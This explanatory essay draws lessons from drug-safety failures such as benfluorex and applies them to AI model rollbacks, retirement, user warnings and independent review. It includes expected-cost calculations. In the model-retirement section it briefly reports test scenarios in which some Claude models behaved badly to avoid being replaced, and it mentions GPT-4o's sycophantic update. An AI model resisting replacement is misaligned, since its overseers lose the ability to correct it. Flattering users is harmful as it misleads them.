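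In 1999 a doctor in Marseille reported a case of heart valve disease in a patient taking benfluorex, but the French drug agency lost track of the report. The drug left the Spanish market in 2003, the same year that a similar case was reported there. In 2006 the French agency learned of 17 cases of dangerously high pressure in the arteries of the lungs and launched another study, while sales continued. It suspended the drug in November 2009, after a hospital doctor, Irène Frachon, linked it to valve disease and a study of insurance records found that users had four times the risk of valve replacement.

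Researchers estimate that benfluorex caused at least 1,300 deaths through valve disease between 1976 and 2009. Nobody knows how many of these an earlier suspension would have prevented, since some happened before the first warnings. But patients would have lost little from a suspension in 1999, because the evidence that the drug helped people with diabetes was weak. In 2021 a Paris court convicted the agency of manslaughter and unintentional injury for the delay and fined it €303,000, according to the law firm Allen & Overy.

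So the decision should depend on what users would lose from the action as well as on the strength of the evidence of harm. Regulators had weak evidence against both drugs at first, but smokers had a lot to lose from a warning about varenicline, while people taking benfluorex had little to lose from its suspension.

Among the drugs in the 2015 review that went on sale after 1950, 47% stayed on the market for more than two years after the first reported death, and this delay had not shortened in 60 years. The first report looks more decisive in hindsight than it could have at the time, but two years is long enough to run a study.

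### Steps for an AI model

A developer has a similar range of measures. The table suggests how much evidence each one needs.

| Step | Evidence that is enough | Cost if the suspicion is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Several specific, unconnected complaints, or one credible report of a death | Staff time |
| Inform users | Credible reports of a serious harm that people can avoid if they know about it | Some people give up a useful tool |
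| Adjust the prompt or safeguards | Transcripts or reruns that show the bad behaviour, even if nobody has shown that it injured anyone | Worse answers for other users |
| Restrict for some groups | Signs of serious harm in a group that the company can identify | People in the group lose something useful |
| Roll back | Reruns in which the new version does worse than the old one, or severe complaints that began with the update and that a smaller fix cannot address | Everyone loses the improvements |
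| Retire for safety | Serious harm that continues after milder steps | Dependent users lose the model |
| Restore | A repaired model that passes the test it failed, or evidence that users lost more than the risk justified | The harm returns |

Severe or irreversible harm justifies acting on weaker evidence than the table suggests. If three families report suicides after similar conversations, the company should change the safeguards while it is still reading the transcripts. It can wait for a proper test before acting on three users' reports that the model has become too chatty.

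A company can also act on weaker evidence when the action is easy to undo, as it was when OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt after the sycophantic update of April 2025. But a quick fix can cause new problems. Anthropic found that one instruction to keep text short made Claude's coding worse.

When a company informs users, it should avoid the ambiguity of the varenicline warning. It could write: "Some users report that this model encouraged them to stop taking prescribed medicines. We do not yet know how common this is. Please check with a doctor or pharmacist before you change a medicine." It should also give a date when it will next update users. OpenAI did not announce the April update because it expected the change to be subtle. It now promises to announce even subtle changes to ChatGPT's models and to explain their known limitations.

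Restrictions work only if the company can tell who belongs to the group. By January 2026, OpenAI had introduced software in most markets to predict which users are under 18, but any such prediction will miss some teenagers and wrongly restrict some adults. People at risk of psychosis are even harder to identify because many, like most of the affected Vanderbilt patients, have never had an episode before.

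Before a rollback, the company should check that the old version is safer. It may have the same fault, or an older one that the update fixed.

### How sure should the company be?

A simple calculation can show how much certainty a rollback needs. Suppose a needless rollback costs 10 units, in lost improvements and disruption, and leaving a harmful model running costs 90. The units are invented, but they put both mistakes on one scale. If p is the probability that the model is harmful:

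Expected cost of leaving it running = 90 × p

Expected cost of rolling it back = 10 × (1 − p)

The two are equal when 90p = 10 − 10p, which gives p = 10%. Above 10%, the company should roll the model back, even though when the probability is only a little higher, the rollback will usually turn out to have been wrong.

This leaves out people who depend on the new version. If they would lose 20 units of benefit in a rollback, whether or not the model harms others, the expected loss from rolling back becomes 20 + 10 × (1 − p), and the threshold rises to 30%. If they would lose 50 units, the threshold rises to 60%.

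The company should count only benefits it has reason to believe are real. If half of the 20 units turn out to be flattery that users would be better off without, the threshold falls to 20%.

It may also be able to roll back the model for most people and let dependent users keep it. Suppose this reduces their loss from 20 units to 5, but leaves 30 of the 90 units of harm in place, because some of the dependent users are among those at risk. The expected costs are then:

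| Probability that the model is harmful | Leave it running | Roll back for most people | Roll back for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 17 | 29 |
| 30% | 27 | 21 | 27 |
| 60% | 54 | 27 | 24 |

If the probability is below about 21%, the company should leave the model running. Between 21% and 50%, it should roll the model back for most people, and above 50%, for everyone. Without the option of a partial rollback, it would have had to wait until the probability reached 30% before doing anything.

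The number of people exposed doesn't change the threshold for rolling back a model. If a harmful model has twice as many users, leaving it running does twice as much harm, but a needless rollback also disrupts twice as many people. A delay in deciding also affects more people, so a company with 100 million users should spend more on getting an answer quickly.

Often the best choice is to run a short test first. If the 90 units of harm would build up evenly over a month, waiting two days adds 6 units if the model is harmful. At a 30% probability that it is, the expected harm from waiting is 1.8 units. That is worth accepting for a rerun that could change the decision, but not for another study that would leave the company as unsure as before.

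The weak point is the estimate of p. A rating of "possible" on the Naranjo scale does not translate into a percentage, and two sensible people may put the probability at 5% and 40%. The company can check whether both numbers lead to the same decision. If they do, it does not need to settle the disagreement. If they don't, the next test should narrow the estimate of p. Before seeing the result of that test, the company should write down its estimates and what result would make it reverse the decision. The FDA might have found it easier to revise the varenicline warning if it had done this in 2009.

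### Retiring a model

A rollback is usually an emergency measure that returns people to a version they know. Companies usually retire a model to save money or make room for newer ones, and this takes a familiar version away from its users. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) explains that the cost and complexity of keeping models available rise roughly in proportion to the number of models.

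A company can retire a model for this reason without evidence of harm, but it has time to prepare people. Users need notice and a period when they can run the old and new models side by side and rewrite instructions that no longer work. Someone who uses a model to communicate because of a disability may need longer access or personal help. If the model is being retired because it is dangerous, long notice would leave people exposed to the danger, so the company should say that safety is the reason and restrict the model in the meantime.

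Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. It acknowledges that retirement has downsides for users who value a particular model, and has published a support page for people who are changing models. As further reasons for the policy, it cites fictional test scenarios in which some Claude models behaved badly to avoid being replaced, and the speculative possibility that models have interests of their own. It therefore interviews each model before retiring it, without promising to grant the model's requests. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that these steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs.

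Stored weights don't help someone who needs a retired model now, but they let the company bring it back if retiring it was a mistake. Anthropic has gone further with Claude Opus 3. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that the company retired the model on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to all paying users of its app, and to outside programmers on request. Anthropic chose Opus 3 partly because many users loved it, and has not promised to do the same for other models.

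OpenAI gave ChatGPT users 15 days' notice before it removed GPT-4o in February 2026, which is short for someone who has built a business around the model. It had restored GPT-4o in August 2025 partly because some users said they needed more time to move important work. It then used their feedback to give newer models a choice of styles, such as "Friendly", and controls for warmth. These options may be enough for people who missed GPT-4o's tone, but they are less likely to help those whose instructions worked only with that model. OpenAI has not publicly promised to keep GPT-4o's weights.

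### Who should decide?

The developer knows most about the model and can act fastest, but its interests may conflict with those of its users. It has a reason to play down a model's harms, because users who are attached to the model keep paying for it, and to play down an old model's benefits, because running it costs money. The developer also holds the logs that others could use to check its claims.

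Regulators are poorly placed to take over. Gailmard and colleagues note that some American agencies already have recall and enforcement powers over unsafe or deceptive products that use AI. But the agencies lack the technical staff and information to use those powers well, and the powers may not be adequate for the newest risks. Amazon's $4 billion investment in Anthropic was 400 times the 2024 budget of the US AI Safety Institute. European drug companies, by contrast, must give the safety committee the data it requests.

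Independent reviewers could fill some of this gap if they had access to the company's records and did not depend on the company for income. They would also need to be independent of the regulator. According to Prescrire, two members of the French drug agency with links to Servier took part in a 2006 decision about benfluorex. The evidence that finally stopped the drug came from people outside the agency who had their own data. Even for drugs, experts disagree about independent review. Onakpoya and colleagues describe an American debate in which some want a separate group to judge safety data after approval and others want to strengthen the FDA instead.

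One objection to independent review is its cost, especially for small companies. A rule could exempt products with few users and charge the largest developers a fee. A public body would collect the fee so that the companies could not choose their reviewers.

Privacy is a more serious objection, because the logs contain some of the most intimate things people write. Sidhu and colleagues warn that it may be possible to identify users even when companies remove names from the data. Reviewers can do much of their work with counts, version records and test results, and could read transcripts only from users who agree. They would still have little direct evidence about people who never complain.

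Review can also be slow. The standard European timetable allows four months for supplying and assessing data, whereas OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o in about a day. A developer should therefore be free to change a prompt or roll back a model immediately, and reviewers should check the decision afterwards. Reviewers should be involved earlier when the company plans to retire a model that many people depend on, because there is time to consult them.

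Reviewers should also examine decisions to do nothing, since the worst failure with benfluorex was years of inaction. They need a record of the complaints a company investigated and dropped. European drug regulators must keep a dated record of their analyses, decisions and reasons, and the European Medicines Agency publishes a list of every signal its safety committee has discussed. If AI developers did the same, outsiders could see how often a company investigates complaints and finds nothing, and check whether it gave up too soon.
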